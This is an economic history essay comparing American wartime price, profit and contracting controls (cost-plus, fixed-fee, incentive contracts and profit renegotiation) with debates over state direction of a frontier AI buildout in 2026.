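# Wartime price and profit controls and state-directed frontier AI buildouts

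## The wartime control system and the AI buildout it is compared with

Between 1940 and 1945 the United States government redirected a private industrial economy to war production. Most firms kept their owners and managers, but officials set the terms of business: what a contractor could charge, how much profit it could keep, whose orders it had to fill first, and who paid for its factory.

A few American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres for artificial intelligence (AI). Armed forces and intelligence agencies use the systems that run in them, and the American and Chinese governments are now deciding how much of AI development to leave to private companies. In a *state-directed buildout* of AI, the government would decide who builds what, on what terms or in what order, regardless of who owns the firms. The war economy is the largest state-directed buildout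 the United States has attempted.

### Why Washington wanted to hold down profits

The First World War had left a poor record of economic mobilization. Wholesale prices in the United States rose by 125 percent between 1914 and 1920, and Losman, Kyriakopoulos and Ahalt, in *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization*, repeat an estimate that inflation raised the cost of the war by about 150 percent. That estimate looks too high beside the rise in wholesale prices, unless munitions prices rose much faster than prices in general. Despite the spending, American ground and air forces fought largely with French and British munitions, as Gropman points out in *Industrial Mobilization*. Some suppliers grew rich, and in the mid-1930s a Senate committee under Gerald Nye held long hearings on the profits of arms makers and bankers.

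War orders produce windfalls because the government needs far more of a product than was made the year before, and few plants can make it. The price rises until the plant with the highest costs can cover its expenses, and every other plant collects the same price and keeps the difference. High prices eventually draw in new capacity, but it may come too late for the war, and in the meantime the Treasury pays the inflated price on every unit.

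Washington also worried that businesses would not take on war work at all. The historian Tassava describes how car makers held back from military work before Pearl Harbor because a firm that converted would lose customers to competitors that didn't. Many executives also expected new factories to glut the market once the war ended. The terms therefore had to attract firms without letting them make fortunes, and most of the wartime instruments were attempts at a compromise between these aims.

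### Who ran the war economy

The Army spent the interwar years writing plans for industrial mobilization. The last, from 1939, was 18 pages long and gave uniformed officers more power over the economy than President Roosevelt would accept, so he improvised. By Gropman's count, four mobilization agencies had failed before Pearl Harbor, and the final supervisory body was not created until May 1943, nearly four years after the first.

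The departments that needed the goods continued to buy them. The War Department bought for the Army and its air forces, the Navy Department for the fleet, and the Maritime Commission, a New Deal agency created in 1936, ordered merchant ships. The War Production Board, which Roosevelt set up in January 1942 under the former Sears Roebuck executive Donald Nelson, settled their competing claims by deciding how much steel, copper and aluminium each got. It also decided which civilian goods factories had to stop making. Its staff was fairly small, with 12,776 employees at the end of 1944, 533 of whom served for a dollar a year or for nothing. The board spent $70.6 million that year.

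Two other bodies handled prices and capital. The Office of Price Administration, which began in April 1941 under a longer name, set legal maximum prices, and Congress gave it statutory powers in January 1942. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender created during the Depression, financed factories that private companies would not pay for and owned many of them through a subsidiary, the Defense Plant Corporation. From May 1943, the Office of War Mobilization oversaw all of these bodies. There, James Byrnes, a former Supreme Court justice, arbitrated between the civilians and the armed services.

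Tassava stresses that American mobilization was much less centralized than British or German mobilization, and that the Army and Navy had almost unchecked control over what they asked for. Accounts differ on how well the system worked. Krug (1945), in *War Production in 1944*, treats the output figures as proof of the War Production Board's effectiveness, but Krug chaired the board and was writing to the president. Gropman is more critical, arguing that the country had abundant raw materials, a large skilled workforce and two oceans to keep bombers away, and could have produced more with better organization.

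These agencies relied on five instruments. Cost-plus contracts repaid a firm's allowable costs and added a fee. Renegotiation recovered earnings that officials judged too high, and an excess profits tax recovered earnings above the level set in the tax code. Price ceilings made it illegal to charge more than a stated maximum. Priority ratings required suppliers to fill some orders before others, and allocation gave each user a fixed quantity of a scarce material. The government also financed plants that private companies ran.

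### How large the war effort was, and how large the AI buildout is

War production was about 2 percent of American output in 1939. By Krug's figures, it was 44 percent in 1943 ($83 billion of $188 billion) and almost as large a share in 1944. Daggett (2010), in *Costs of Major U.S. Wars*, counts defence spending in the federal budget and finds a lower peak of 37.5 percent of GDP in 1945, compared with 14.1 percent in 1919.

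Munitions output rose sevenfold, from $8.46 billion in 1941 to $61.31 billion in 1944. The War Production Board valued every year's output at August 1943 unit costs, so inflation does not explain the rise. In May 1940, Roosevelt asked for the capacity to build 50,000 aircraft, which people thought was unrealistic. American factories built 96,359 in 1944.

AI investment is very large for peacetime. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts investment in data centres and their equipment at about 2.5 percent of GDP, or roughly $840 billion a year. Company figures are similar. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 percent from a year before, and expect to spend $720–740 billion over the full year. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects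 more than $800 billion for those four companies plus Oracle.

The company totals are only a rough guide to AI spending, as the Federal Reserve (2026) has cautioned, because they include projects unrelated to AI and because the companies increasingly lease data centres instead of building them. Some of the growth also reflects higher prices. Federal Reserve staff economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that memory chips and other direct inputs to data centres have become more expensive.

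The war took nearly eighteen times as large a share of the economy as the AI buildout takes now. Van Nieuwerburgh expects AI investment to average about 3.6 percent of GDP over 2025–2032, which would exceed the canal, railway, highway and telecoms booms but still be less than a tenth of the war's 1943 share. The growth rates are closer. Munitions output grew by 79 percent in 1943, close to the 84 percent in Fitzgerald's tally, although it had nearly quadrupled in 1942.

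Furman used the Federal Reserve's large model of the American economy to estimate the buildout's effect on GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, data-centre investment above its earlier trend had reached 1.3 percent of GDP, but in the model it had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent with the accompanying stock market boom. Imports account for most of the gap, since a server made abroad adds nothing to American output. As Furman says, this is one model, and it leaves out any productivity gains from using AI.

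The war had a much bigger effect partly because it started from a slump. In 1940, 14.6 percent of the labour force was unemployed, and national output grew by about 18 percent a year from 1941 to 1943. The economy of 2026 is already at what the Federal Reserve considers full employment. A government that pushed for a faster AI buildout today would pull electricians, turbines and credit away from other uses to a degree that officials in 1940 did not have to worry about.

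### What the AI supply chain consists of

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work of building them. *Compute* means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers need to train and run those models. Behind any frontier model stands a chain of quite different businesses:

- The chip designer draws up the specialized processors. Nvidia, in California, is the largest.
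- The chip factory makes them. Nvidia owns none and relies mainly on TSMC in Taiwan.
- The memory maker supplies the fast memory that sits beside each processor. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, dominate that business together with the American firm Micron.
- The cloud company buys the finished equipment, houses it in data centres and rents out the computing. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle all do this.
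- The AI lab, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the models.
- The power supplier generates and delivers the electricity.

Some firms cover several links. Google designs chips, runs a cloud and has its own lab, Google DeepMind.

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a typical training campus drawing 200 megawatts, about as much electricity as 170,000 American households use, costs roughly $8.2 billion. Some $5.6 billion of that is computing equipment, $2.2 billion is the building and its systems, and $0.4 billion is extra power infrastructure. The power costs little relative to the chips, but a campus cannot run without it, and access to electricity, transmission lines and suitable sites now limits expansion as much as chips do.

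The AI labs get most of the political attention, but they have less money than the cloud companies, whose balance sheets and credit ratings finance much of the labs' computing. The cloud company is probably the closest equivalent to a wartime *prime contractor*, the firm that dealt directly with the government and bought from the suppliers below it. A policy that applied only to the labs would not cover most of the capital spending.

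### Degrees of state direction

A government can intervene in an industry in many ways short of owning it. The steps below run roughly from least to most intrusive, though governments do not take them in order. The entries for 2026 draw mainly on The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published soon after a White House executive order on frontier models that June.

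| Step | What the government does | United States, 2026 | China, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Requires firms to disclose training runs, computing clusters or safety results | Required by a 2023 order that President Trump rescinded in January 2025 | Compulsory filing and registration of models |
| Testing | Examines models, before release or after | Voluntary, with a 30-day route for early government access | Compulsory evaluations |
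| Procurement | Buys the product and shapes it as a customer | Extensive, including classified military and intelligence use | Purchases of computing services; little sign of military work by the leading labs |
| Priority orders | Puts its own needs, or chosen users, first in the queue | Legal power in the Defense Production Act of 1950 | Officials steer computing capacity to favoured users |
| Part ownership | Holds shares | A stake in the chipmaker Intel; talks about stakes in AI labs | State-owned firms build computing platforms; the leading labs are private or nearly so |
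| Full ownership | Runs the firm | None of the leading labs | None of the leading labs |

US government involvement is mostly limited to testing and procurement, though it has both grown and shrunk. The 2023 order used the Defense Production Act, which preserves wartime priority and financing powers, to make developers report to the government. Trump cancelled the order on his first day back in office. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, by May 2026 his White House was considering a formal role in vetting new models, after Anthropic built Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, and withheld it from the public. The Commerce Department had meanwhile signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

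The answer also varies across the AI supply chain. The US government already owns part of a chip manufacturer, but it gets early access to the labs' models only with their consent.

China has gone further in practice without taking over its labs. Beijing can work through registration rules, data rules, state purchasing and direct instructions to managers, so it has less need to seize the labs formally. Seizing them would also be risky, because a nationalized lab that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing. The Cairo Review concludes that China is closer than the United States to steering its labs in practice, but further from formally owning them than many American analysts assume.

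For the United States, it expects something like the defence industry, with private owners, heavy dependence on public contracts, compulsory reporting, and government priority in a crisis. This resembles the system the US government built in 1942.

### The argument over going further

The security case for more state direction starts from what the labs have done. A company that withholds a model because it is too dangerous to sell has accepted that some capabilities are not ordinary products, and someone then has to decide who gets them. When the government temporarily restricted access to another Anthropic model, Fable 5, in June 2026, no one had clear authority to make that decision, so officials, a cloud company and the lab worked it out as they went. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models also raised the question of who decides. People who accept this argument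 can still disagree about how much state power it justifies, because clear rules on testing and release would address most of the security concern without any change of ownership.

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, argue that the US government should take over OpenAI and Anthropic if the markets reject them (*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, 2026). They reason that frontier models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, that the leading ones behave much alike, and that free models trail them by only a few months. A lab could therefore be useful to millions of people and still never repay its investors. Under their proposal, public bodies like the national laboratories would do the research, and the computing side would operate like a water or electricity utility. Investors would get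 no bailout, and researchers would move to something like civil service pay.

The plan has two weak points. If free models are only months behind, the public would keep most of the benefit even if both companies vanished, so the case for buying the remainder must depend on safety or control of the frontier. The pay proposal is also hard to reconcile with keeping the staff, who are most of what the government would be acquiring. Schneier and Sanders accept that some would leave.

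Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opposes all of it, including the proposals from that year for government shares in the labs. R Street is a free-market think tank, and the argument is a classic one: competition is how an economy finds out which ideas work. Officials who co-owned the labs would have to choose which firms to support and which technical approaches to pursue, and they would choose on political grounds. Broad taxes and general regulations could deal with the real problems. (Thierer calls government shareholding "soft" nationalization. The Cairo Review uses the phrase for controls that stop short of ownership, so the two can seem to disagree about facts when they only differ over a word.)

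This objection is stronger the more there is left to discover. The Army of 1942 knew that it wanted bombers and roughly what a bomber was, so it lost little by not letting a market decide. Nobody has a comparable specification for advanced AI, which supports Thierer's view. But if the leading models are as alike as Schneier and Sanders think, the companies now competing are not exploring very widely either.

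### Three differences from the 1940s

The AI buildout is taking place without a declared war. Even with France defeated and Britain under bombardment, American car makers did not fully convert to war production until 1942, after Pearl Harbor had settled the political argument. War gave officials emergency statutes, a public that would put up with rationing, and a military customer that could say what it needed. Firms accepted controls that they expected to lapse with victory, and the War Production Board closed in November 1945. Competition with China over AI has no comparable endpoint, so an emergency power over AI could easily become permanent.

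Federal money paid for about 64 percent of new industrial facilities in both 1942 and 1943, which gave Washington a say in what was built and where. AI companies have abundant private capital and have not needed public money on anything like that scale, so they can turn down terms they dislike. That could change, because Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the capital spending of the five largest builders will exceed their combined operating cash flow in 2026 for the first time, and they are turning to leases, joint ventures and private credit to cover the difference. A government offer that seems unnecessary in a boom would be more attractive after a credit squeeze, which is also when Schneier and Sanders would have the state step in.

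The AI buildout also depends on key suppliers abroad. In 1944 the United States imported $3.8 billion of goods, about 2 percent of its output, so Washington could give orders to nearly every factory that mattered. Furman assumes that 75 percent of the extra data-centre investment goes on imports, with import shares of about 90 percent for computers and 10 percent for construction. Under American law, Washington can require an American plant to serve a particular customer first, but it has to bargain or pay to get the same priority at a factory in Taiwan or South Korea.

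In one wartime case, the United States did lose a vital foreign supply. Japan's conquests in Southeast Asia cut off most of America's natural rubber, and the United States replaced it by raising synthetic rubber output from 8,383 long tons in 1941 to 753,111 in 1944. Chemists already knew how to make synthetic rubber when the programme began, and the federal government paid for the plants. Advanced chips would be harder to replace, because foreign firms hold much of the manufacturing knowledge.

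## Cost-plus contracts

In peacetime the US Navy bought its buildings at a fixed price. It drew up complete plans, advertised for bids and paid the winner the amount of the bid, whatever the work ended up costing. This works only if bidders can estimate the cost, and in the rush to rearm after 1940 they often couldn't.

### Why a fixed price fails for an untried product

General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's supply services, explained to a Senate subcommittee in 1942 why war contracts were hard to price. The Army was asking firms to make things they had never made, including some that nobody had made. Costs would be high while a firm converted its plant and trained its workers, then drop suddenly, and neither the firm nor the Army could foresee when or how far. Marbury and Bowie, who worked on contracts as War Department lawyers, reproduce the testimony in *Renegotiation and Procurement*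 and compare wartime pricing to a game played in blindfolds.

The product also kept changing. Lloyd, writing in *Pricing in War Contracts* as the War Department's assistant director for pricing, says this was because engineers improved the weapons, the enemy introduced new ones, and the fighting moved to places that needed different quantities and features. Under a fixed price, each change meant negotiating the price again.

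A careful bidder who cannot estimate the cost of a fixed-price contract adds an allowance for everything that might go wrong. If little goes wrong, the government has paid for problems that never occurred. A rash bidder leaves the allowance out, wins the contract and may run out of money halfway through. The Naval Historical Center's *Building the Navy's Bases in World War II* describes both kinds of bidder and reports that the rash bidders' losses often led to serious delays. Streb (2009), in *Negotiating contract types and contract clauses in the German construction industry*, found that when the war made costs harder to predict, German builders persuaded officials either to use cost-plus terms or to add a risk premium to the fixed price.

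A buyer can also overpay because the seller knows more. *Cost Efficiency of Defense Procurement* (Euske and Wang, 2012) distinguishes the premium a cautious firm charges for risk from the extra an opportunistic firm collects when the government cannot dispute its estimate.

Fixed-price contracts were also slow to arrange. They required surveys, complete plans and bidding, which would have taken at least a year for the new air bases at Midway, Wake and other Pacific islands. Congress authorized work on the bases in April 1939, and the Navy awarded a cost-plus contract for them on 5 August, less than a month before the war in Europe began.

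### Who carries the risk under each form

Call the actual cost of the work C. The contract forms differ in how the contractor's profit moves as C moves.

- Under a *cost-plus-a-percentage-of-cost contract*, the government pays (1 + r)C, where r is the agreed percentage. Profit is rC, so it rises with every dollar spent.
- Under a *cost-plus-a-fixed-fee contract* (CPFF), the government pays C + F. The fee F is a sum in dollars, which the parties set at the start from the estimated cost.
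- Under an incentive contract, the parties agree on a target cost T, a target profit F and a share b. Profit is F + b(T − C), so the contractor keeps the fraction b of any saving and loses the fraction b of any overrun.

The other contracts are special cases of the incentive formula. Setting b to zero gives the fixed-fee contract, and setting b to one gives an ordinary fixed price of T + F. The percentage contract has a negative share, because its profit rC equals rT − r(T − C), which is the incentive formula with F = rT and b = −r.

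Suppose the government commissions a computing cluster for AI training with a target cost of $10 billion, and the cluster ends up costing $13 billion. The fixed fee is 4 percent of the target cost ($0.4 billion), the percentage fee is 4 percent of the actual cost, and the contractor's share of the overrun under the incentive form is 20 percent. The last row shows an ordinary fixed-price contract for comparison.

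| Contract | Government pays | Builder's profit | Who covers the extra $3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage of cost | $13.52 billion | $0.52 billion | The government, which also pays $0.12 billion in extra fee |
| Fixed fee | $13.40 billion | $0.40 billion | The government |
| Incentive, 20 percent share | $12.80 billion | Loss of $0.20 billion | The government $2.4 billion, the builder $0.6 billion |
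| Fixed price | $10.40 billion | Loss of $2.60 billion | The builder |

Under the percentage contract, the builder earns an extra $120 million for running over budget. Under the fixed fee, the overrun neither raises nor lowers its profit. Under the fixed price, a company the size of Amazon could absorb the loss, but a smaller cloud firm might go bankrupt and leave the cluster unfinished. Real incentive contracts often limit these outcomes. Fixed-price incentive contracts make the contractor pay all costs above a ceiling, and cost-plus incentive contracts guarantee a minimum fee, which would spare the builder the $0.2 billion loss.

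A builder who takes on part of the risk will want a higher fee. Cross (1966), in *A Reappraisal of Cost Incentives in Defense Contracts*, estimated that the US government had to add about 2.5 percent of target cost to a contractor's profit to move it from a fixed fee to an incentive contract with a 20 percent share. For the cluster, that raises the target profit to $0.65 billion and the government's bill after the overrun to $13.05 billion, $350 million less than under the fixed fee. But if the cluster came in on target, the government would pay $250 million more than under the fixed fee. The two contracts cost the government the same at an overrun of 12.5 percent, and below that the incentive contract saves money only if it makes the builder more careful.

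### The ban on percentage fees and the cap on fixed ones

The Navy relied on percentage contracts in the First World War, and their obvious flaw drew much criticism. Accounts differ on when they were banned. Bokel and Clark write in *Acquisition in World War II* that Congress soon outlawed them. According to the Naval Historical Center, the Navy had no authority to use any cost-plus contract between the end of that war and 1939, and an explicit prohibition came later. The ban was clearly in place by 27 December 1941, when Roosevelt's Executive Order 9001 let agencies buy without advertising, taking bids or requiring bonds, and forbade only percentage contracts.

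Congress allowed the fixed fee back in stages. A law of April 1939 permitted it for bases outside the continental United States, with a fee of up to 10 percent of the estimated cost. In June 1940 Congress extended it to work inside the country, and later laws cut the maximum to 6 percent and then 4 percent. Fees actually averaged 2.84 percent of estimated cost on the 416 fixed-fee contracts that the Navy's construction bureau signed between August 1939 and September 1943. DuPont, which built and ran the Hanford plutonium works, took a fee of one dollar. US law still bans the percentage form, but its caps on fixed fees are now higher, at 15 percent of estimated cost for research and development and 10 percent for most other work.

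The contractor had to cover some of its costs out of the fee, because the Navy refused to repay most head-office expenses, interest on working capital, executive salaries and bonuses, or any part of an employee's salary above $9,000. Admiral Ben Moreell, the head of the construction bureau, argued that this gave the firm a reason to hurry. A contractor that finished in six months instead of eight paid for its head office for two fewer months and kept more of the fee.

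Moreell's case has a gap, though, because the Navy enlarged jobs enormously and set an additional fee each time. The Pacific island contract of July 1940 grew from $30.9 million to more than $340 million before it ended in December 1943. A contractor gained nothing by overspending on a building, but it did gain by getting more buildings added to the contract. Moreell maintained that the work was also economical, but that is hard to judge because, by his own account, the jobs were seldom alike enough to compare their costs.

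### How much of the buying was cost-plus

The Naval Historical Center says "almost three-fourths" of the value of the Navy's wartime construction contracts was in fixed-fee contracts, but its own table shows 48 percent ($4.25 billion of $8.78 billion). The difference may come from a separate category of advance-base and confidential contracts worth $2.75 billion, some of which were probably also cost-plus. There were 458 fixed-fee contracts, averaging about $9 million, compared with 5,594 lump-sum contracts averaging about $220,000.

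Accounts conflict on which type of contract was most common across the war effort. Bokel and Clark say it was the fixed-fee contract, while Euske and Wang say the government relied almost exclusively on fixed prices and turned to cost-plus only after 1945. The Navy's own books show that Euske and Wang's description is wrong for construction. The Army's purchases of weapons and supplies lay somewhere in between. Marbury and Bowie recall that fixed-fee contracts "threatened to become widespread" in Army purchasing early in 1942, and that officials looked for a substitute. The substitute was a fixed price that the parties could adjust, so sorting contracts into cost-plus and fixed-price would misdescribe many of the Army's.

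### What officials disliked about the fixed fee

The main objection to cost-plus-a-fixed-fee contracts was that the contractor had no reason to keep costs down. Another was the paperwork. Because the government repaid costs, it had to decide which ones counted. The War and Navy Departments' *Explanation of Principles for Determination of Costs Under Government Contracts* sorted expenses into those the government would accept, those it would refuse and those it would accept up to a limit. The government also had to check the bills. The War Department amended its May 1945 audit manual for fixed-fee supply contracts four times in a year, then replaced it with *Administrative Audit Procedures for Cost-Plus-A-Fixed-Fee Supply Contracts* (1946).

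Lloyd argued that a firm able to pass on every cost would not resist higher wages or dearer materials, and would draw labour and materials away from other factories. Many people in government and industry thought high costs mattered little in a war, because output was what counted and taxes could collect the excess afterwards. Lloyd replied by quoting a British parliamentary committee, which held that output that cost a lot of money must also have used a lot of labour and materials. This is only partly true, since a high price may also reflect a large profit, which uses neither. But it holds for cost-plus contracts, where the money goes on actual labour and materials.

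The best account of hoarding is Williamson's *The Economics of Defense Contracting* (1967), on the postwar arms industry. Officials chose contractors largely for the plant and skilled people they already had. Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, an extra engineer cost the firm nothing and improved its chances of winning the next job. So firms kept engineers, technicians and skilled workers they did not currently need, and did work in-house that specialist suppliers could have done more cheaply. Williamson adds that the Pentagon's buyers were comfortable with vague, uncertain projects because almost any overrun on them could be defended.

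The engineers and researchers who can train frontier models are in short supply, as machinists were in 1942. If a cost-type contract reimbursed their salaries in full, the government would be paying for labs to outbid each other for them. The Navy's $9,000 limit addressed this problem. The federal government still caps the pay that contractors can charge to cost-type contracts at well under $1 million a year, far less than the leading labs pay their most sought-after researchers. A lab would have to pay the difference out of its fee.

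### Moving to fixed prices as experience grew

In March 1942 the War Department authorized two clauses that put off the pricing decision until somebody knew the costs. Under the first, the contractor stated its cost estimates, began production and reported what a test run had actually cost. If the cost was below the estimate, the price dropped automatically. Under the second, the parties met after part of the work and could move the price either way. From then on the price held, so the firm kept whatever it saved. Officials had to reset the price early, while there was still enough of the order left for savings to be worth pursuing. (Congress soon borrowed the word "renegotiation" for a much broader power to recover profits after the fact.)

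A buyer who waited could learn from how producers' prices changed. In Lloyd's figures, one producer of a standard item cut its price from $5.00 to $2.50 between February 1942 and March 1943, while another cut its price only from $7.00 to $6.00. Officials could use the first firm's price to press the second for a lower one.

The Navy's construction bureau switched to lump-sum contracts in 1943, when it could finally draw up proper plans before work began. It awarded 41 lump-sum contracts of $1 million or more between July 1940 and March 1943, and 201 between then and June 1945. It also ended most of the fixed-fee contracts still running and finished the work on lump-sum terms. Moreell insisted that he was not dissatisfied with the fixed fee and still thought it best where speed mattered most. After the war, this sequence became the standard plan for new aircraft. According to *The Jetmakers*,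 the plan was to use fixed-fee contracts while nobody could estimate costs to within 30 percent, then negotiate fixed prices for later production lots.

### What happened when German aircraft makers lost cost-plus

Until 1937 the German aviation ministry paid aircraft makers their costs plus a percentage. By late 1936 its officials were complaining that the firms made no effort to raise productivity and were padding their labour costs to earn more. In spring 1937 the ministry switched to fixed prices for series production. It based the price of each batch on the cost of earlier batches and the improvement it expected. A firm that produced the batch for less kept the difference, up to a profit of 10 percent of sales. Officials then read the firm's books and used them to price the next batches.

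In *Demystifying the German "Armament Miracle" During World War II*, Budraß, Scherner and Streb (2005) used the reports of a state-owned auditing company to study seven aircraft firms, which made up about half of the industry. Value added per production worker grew by 17.3 percent a year in 1938 and 1939, 9.2 percent in 1940, 6 percent in 1941, and less than 4 percent a year in 1942 and 1943. At three firms building the Ju 88 bomber, average labour per aircraft fell from 100,000 hours in October 1939 to 15,317 in August 1941. Most of the productivity gain came before 1942, when Albert Speer became armaments minister and the government issued a general order to replace cost-plus contracts. Historians had often credited Speer and the order with the gain, but the order changed nothing in the aircraft industry, where contracts were already fixed-price.

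This is good evidence against the Speer story but weaker evidence for fixed prices. The growth figures begin in 1938, so they include no cost-plus years for comparison, and no firm stayed on cost-plus while its rivals changed. In 1938 the ministry also told the industry to concentrate on a few types of aircraft. This gave each factory a long run of one product, and labour per aircraft falls steeply in a long run under most kinds of contract. Budraß and colleagues attribute the gains to learning, and argue that the fixed price gave managers a reason to apply what they learned. The title of the study's later version, *Fixed-price contracts, learning, and outsourcing* (Budrass, Scherner and Streb, 2010), also mentions outsourcing. Production costs also fell because the firms replaced German workers with forced foreign labourers and prisoners, whom they paid less. By March 1944, concentration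 camp prisoners made up 53 percent of the production workers at Heinkel's Oranienburg plant.

Junkers faced three price cuts during two accounting years of Ju 88 production. Its profit per aircraft fell with each cut and rose again while the new price held. Budraß and colleagues suspect that Junkers sometimes held back an improvement until the next price had taken effect, because showing it earlier would have led to a deeper cut. Officials further weakened the incentive to improve by taking back profits. In 1940, for example, they cut the profits of the aircraft maker Arado from 13.5 to 9 percent of sales. The ministry had also left prototypes and repairs on cost-plus contracts, so a firm could charge the overheads of its fixed-price bombers to a prototype, and the auditors' reports would not have revealed it.

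### A rubber comparison, and padded targets

The synthetic rubber programmes of Germany and the United States come closer to a controlled comparison, because both made the same product. Streb's *Can Politicians Speed Up Long-Term Technological Change?* reports that unit costs at IG Farben's Schkopau plant, which worked to government-set prices, fell 36 percent between 1939 and early 1944. Unit costs at the American plants, which worked on cost-plus terms and drew their expenses straight from a government bank account, fell 61 percent between 1943 and 1949. Nearly all of the American drop, however, came from making the main ingredient, butadiene, from oil instead of grain alcohol, which was much more expensive. Streb calculates that if the plants had used oil from the start, their costs would have stayed almost flat, at 14.2 cents a pound in 1943 and 13.8 cents in 1949.

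Two things soften the contrast. Two-thirds of the German saving came in the first year, when a new plant's costs would have fallen anyway, and Streb leaves open how much forced labour contributed. The American operators were also competing to show the highest output, and between 1943 and 1944 they raised production of the main type from 185,000 to 681,000 tonnes. The German industry never produced more than 111,000. The American contract gave Washington the rapid increase in output it wanted.

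By the 1960s the Pentagon was moving work from fixed-fee to incentive contracts. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told Congress that each dollar moved out of fixed-fee contracts saved at least ten cents, and overruns were smaller and rarer under the new terms. Cross pointed out that an overrun is the gap between the actual cost and a target that the contractor helped to set. If the builder of the $13 billion cluster foresees the true cost and negotiates a target of $12.5 billion instead of $10 billion, the reported overrun drops from 30 percent to 4 percent even though the cluster costs the same. Contractors might also accept a large share of the cost risk only on predictable jobs, or get cost increases reclassified as changes to the specification, which raises the target.

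Cross tested these explanations on Air Force contracts. Among contracts that finished under target, savings were smaller where the contractor's share was larger, the opposite of what we would expect if sharing made firms frugal. Among those that ran over, overruns were smaller where the negotiated profit rate was higher, which suggests bargaining over targets. If the targets were accurate, the Air Force saved 3.5 percent on incentive contracts over 1959–64 and lost 5 percent on those of 1964, after subtracting the higher fees. Since some targets were padded, the true result was worse. Costs on such projects vary so much that few of these results can be firm, but McNamara's ten-cent figure looks very unlikely.

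Cross also noticed that the share of extra costs a contractor bears on paper overstates its incentive to control them. Suppose a contractor bears 20 percent of extra costs, and 30 percent of those costs are wages for engineers it would have kept on the payroll anyway. For each dollar of unnecessary work, it is reimbursed 80 cents but spends only an additional 70, so it gains ten cents. An AI lab that has rented a cluster for several years can gain in the same way by using idle chips for unnecessary work, because it owes the rent anyway.

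France moved nearly all its weapons buying to fixed prices from the late 1980s. Euske and Wang cite overruns of 5 to 10 percent there, against an average of 26 percent in the United States, but they don't think the contract form explains the difference. The French state controls most of its arms industry, and its procurement agency has a staff of about 54,000, including some of the country's best engineers, so it knows roughly what a weapon should cost. A buyer with neither that knowledge nor competing bidders would probably pay more under a fixed price than under cost-plus, and a government buying a frontier model is more or less in that position.

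### Which AI work is an untried weapon and which a repeat order

A standard data centre is close to a repeat order, since several firms have built many of them. A buyer can compare bids, and most of the cost is equipment with a market price. Memory prices have been rising, but a contract can adjust for those and fix the rest. The first cluster to use a new generation of chips, or a site hardened against foreign intelligence services, is more like an early production lot. For these projects, it would be better to reset the price after the first building than to rely on a guess made in advance.

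A new training run is the part of an AI buildout most like an untried weapon, because a lab can't predict how many experiments will fail beforehand or what the finished model will be able to do. The lab can calculate the computing bill from the number of chips and the weeks it will use them, so it could honestly quote a fixed price for a run of a given size, but not for a model that meets a specified standard of performance.

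Williamson proposed breaking weapons systems into separable parts, and the idea carries over well to AI. The government could buy the building, chips and power at fixed prices and keep cost-plus terms for the research. The German prototypes show the risk of this split, because a lab would use the same staff and cluster for a government model at cost and for its own products at a profit. The fixed-price part would also need frequent repricing. Henschel, one of the Ju 88's producers, worked on that bomber for five years, whereas Nvidia now replaces its leading AI chip about once a year.

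Federal AI buying already uses all the main types of contract. The national laboratories, which run some of the government's largest AI computers, operate under cost-type contracts. Subscriptions are fixed-price. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, arranged chatbot access from OpenAI and Anthropic at $1 per agency for a year. The Pentagon's main cloud contract, awarded to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in 2022 with a ceiling of $9 billion, combines fixed prices with payment by the hour.

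For frontier models the Pentagon has used *other transaction agreements*, which Congress created outside the ordinary procurement rules to attract firms that avoid government work. In mid-2025 it signed one worth up to $200 million with each of OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, though it later fell out with Anthropic over military use. The award notice for OpenAI's agreement describes a prototype at a fixed amount. None of the four pays for a frontier training run, so the labs and their investors still cover that cost.

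These agreements are quick to sign, partly because the usual federal rules on cost accounting and certified cost data mostly don't apply to them. The government gets a working prototype but learns little about what it cost to make. That does little harm while investors are paying. But if Washington had to commission a training run itself, its officials would have to negotiate a fee or a target cost for work that only the lab knew how to price.

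## Profit renegotiation and wartime taxes

When nobody can price a weapon in advance, the buyer can review the seller's profits afterward. Congress adopted this method, called *renegotiation*, in section 403 of an appropriations act that became law on 28 April 1942. Officials reviewed a contractor's total war profits for a year and recovered whatever they found excessive. Most of the same firms also owed the *excess profits tax*, which would have taken much of that money anyway, so renegotiation raised much less new revenue than its published totals.

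### Why Congress gave up on flat limits

Simple limits had a poor record. In 1897 Congress told the Navy to pay no more than $300 a ton for armour plate, which had been costing between $574 and $671. The manufacturers refused to make any. Congress raised the limit to $400 when war with Spain broke out, then lowered it to $300 in 1899, and the Navy again got no bids near that price. In *Profit Limitation Controls Prior to the Present War*, the Navy Department lawyers Hensel and McClung judged the attempt a complete failure.

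The Vinson-Trammell Act of 1934 limited profits on naval ships and aircraft to 10 percent of the contract price, and in June 1940 Congress lowered the limit to 8 percent. According to Smith (1969), in *The United States Renegotiation Board*, contractors then turned away from American orders because foreign ones paid better, and within months Congress suspended the percentage limits for any firm that owed the new excess profits tax.

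Two events in early 1942 reopened the question of limiting war profits. In February the Supreme Court let Bethlehem Steel keep a 22 percent profit on ships from the First World War, because nothing in the contract allowed the government to take it back. A congressional committee then investigated Jack and Heintz, a maker of aircraft equipment that gave its workers very high pay, free lunches and the use of company resorts, largely at the government's expense. After this became public, the company cut $10 million from its $50 million of outstanding contracts. On 28 March the House voted to limit profit on every war contract to 6 percent.

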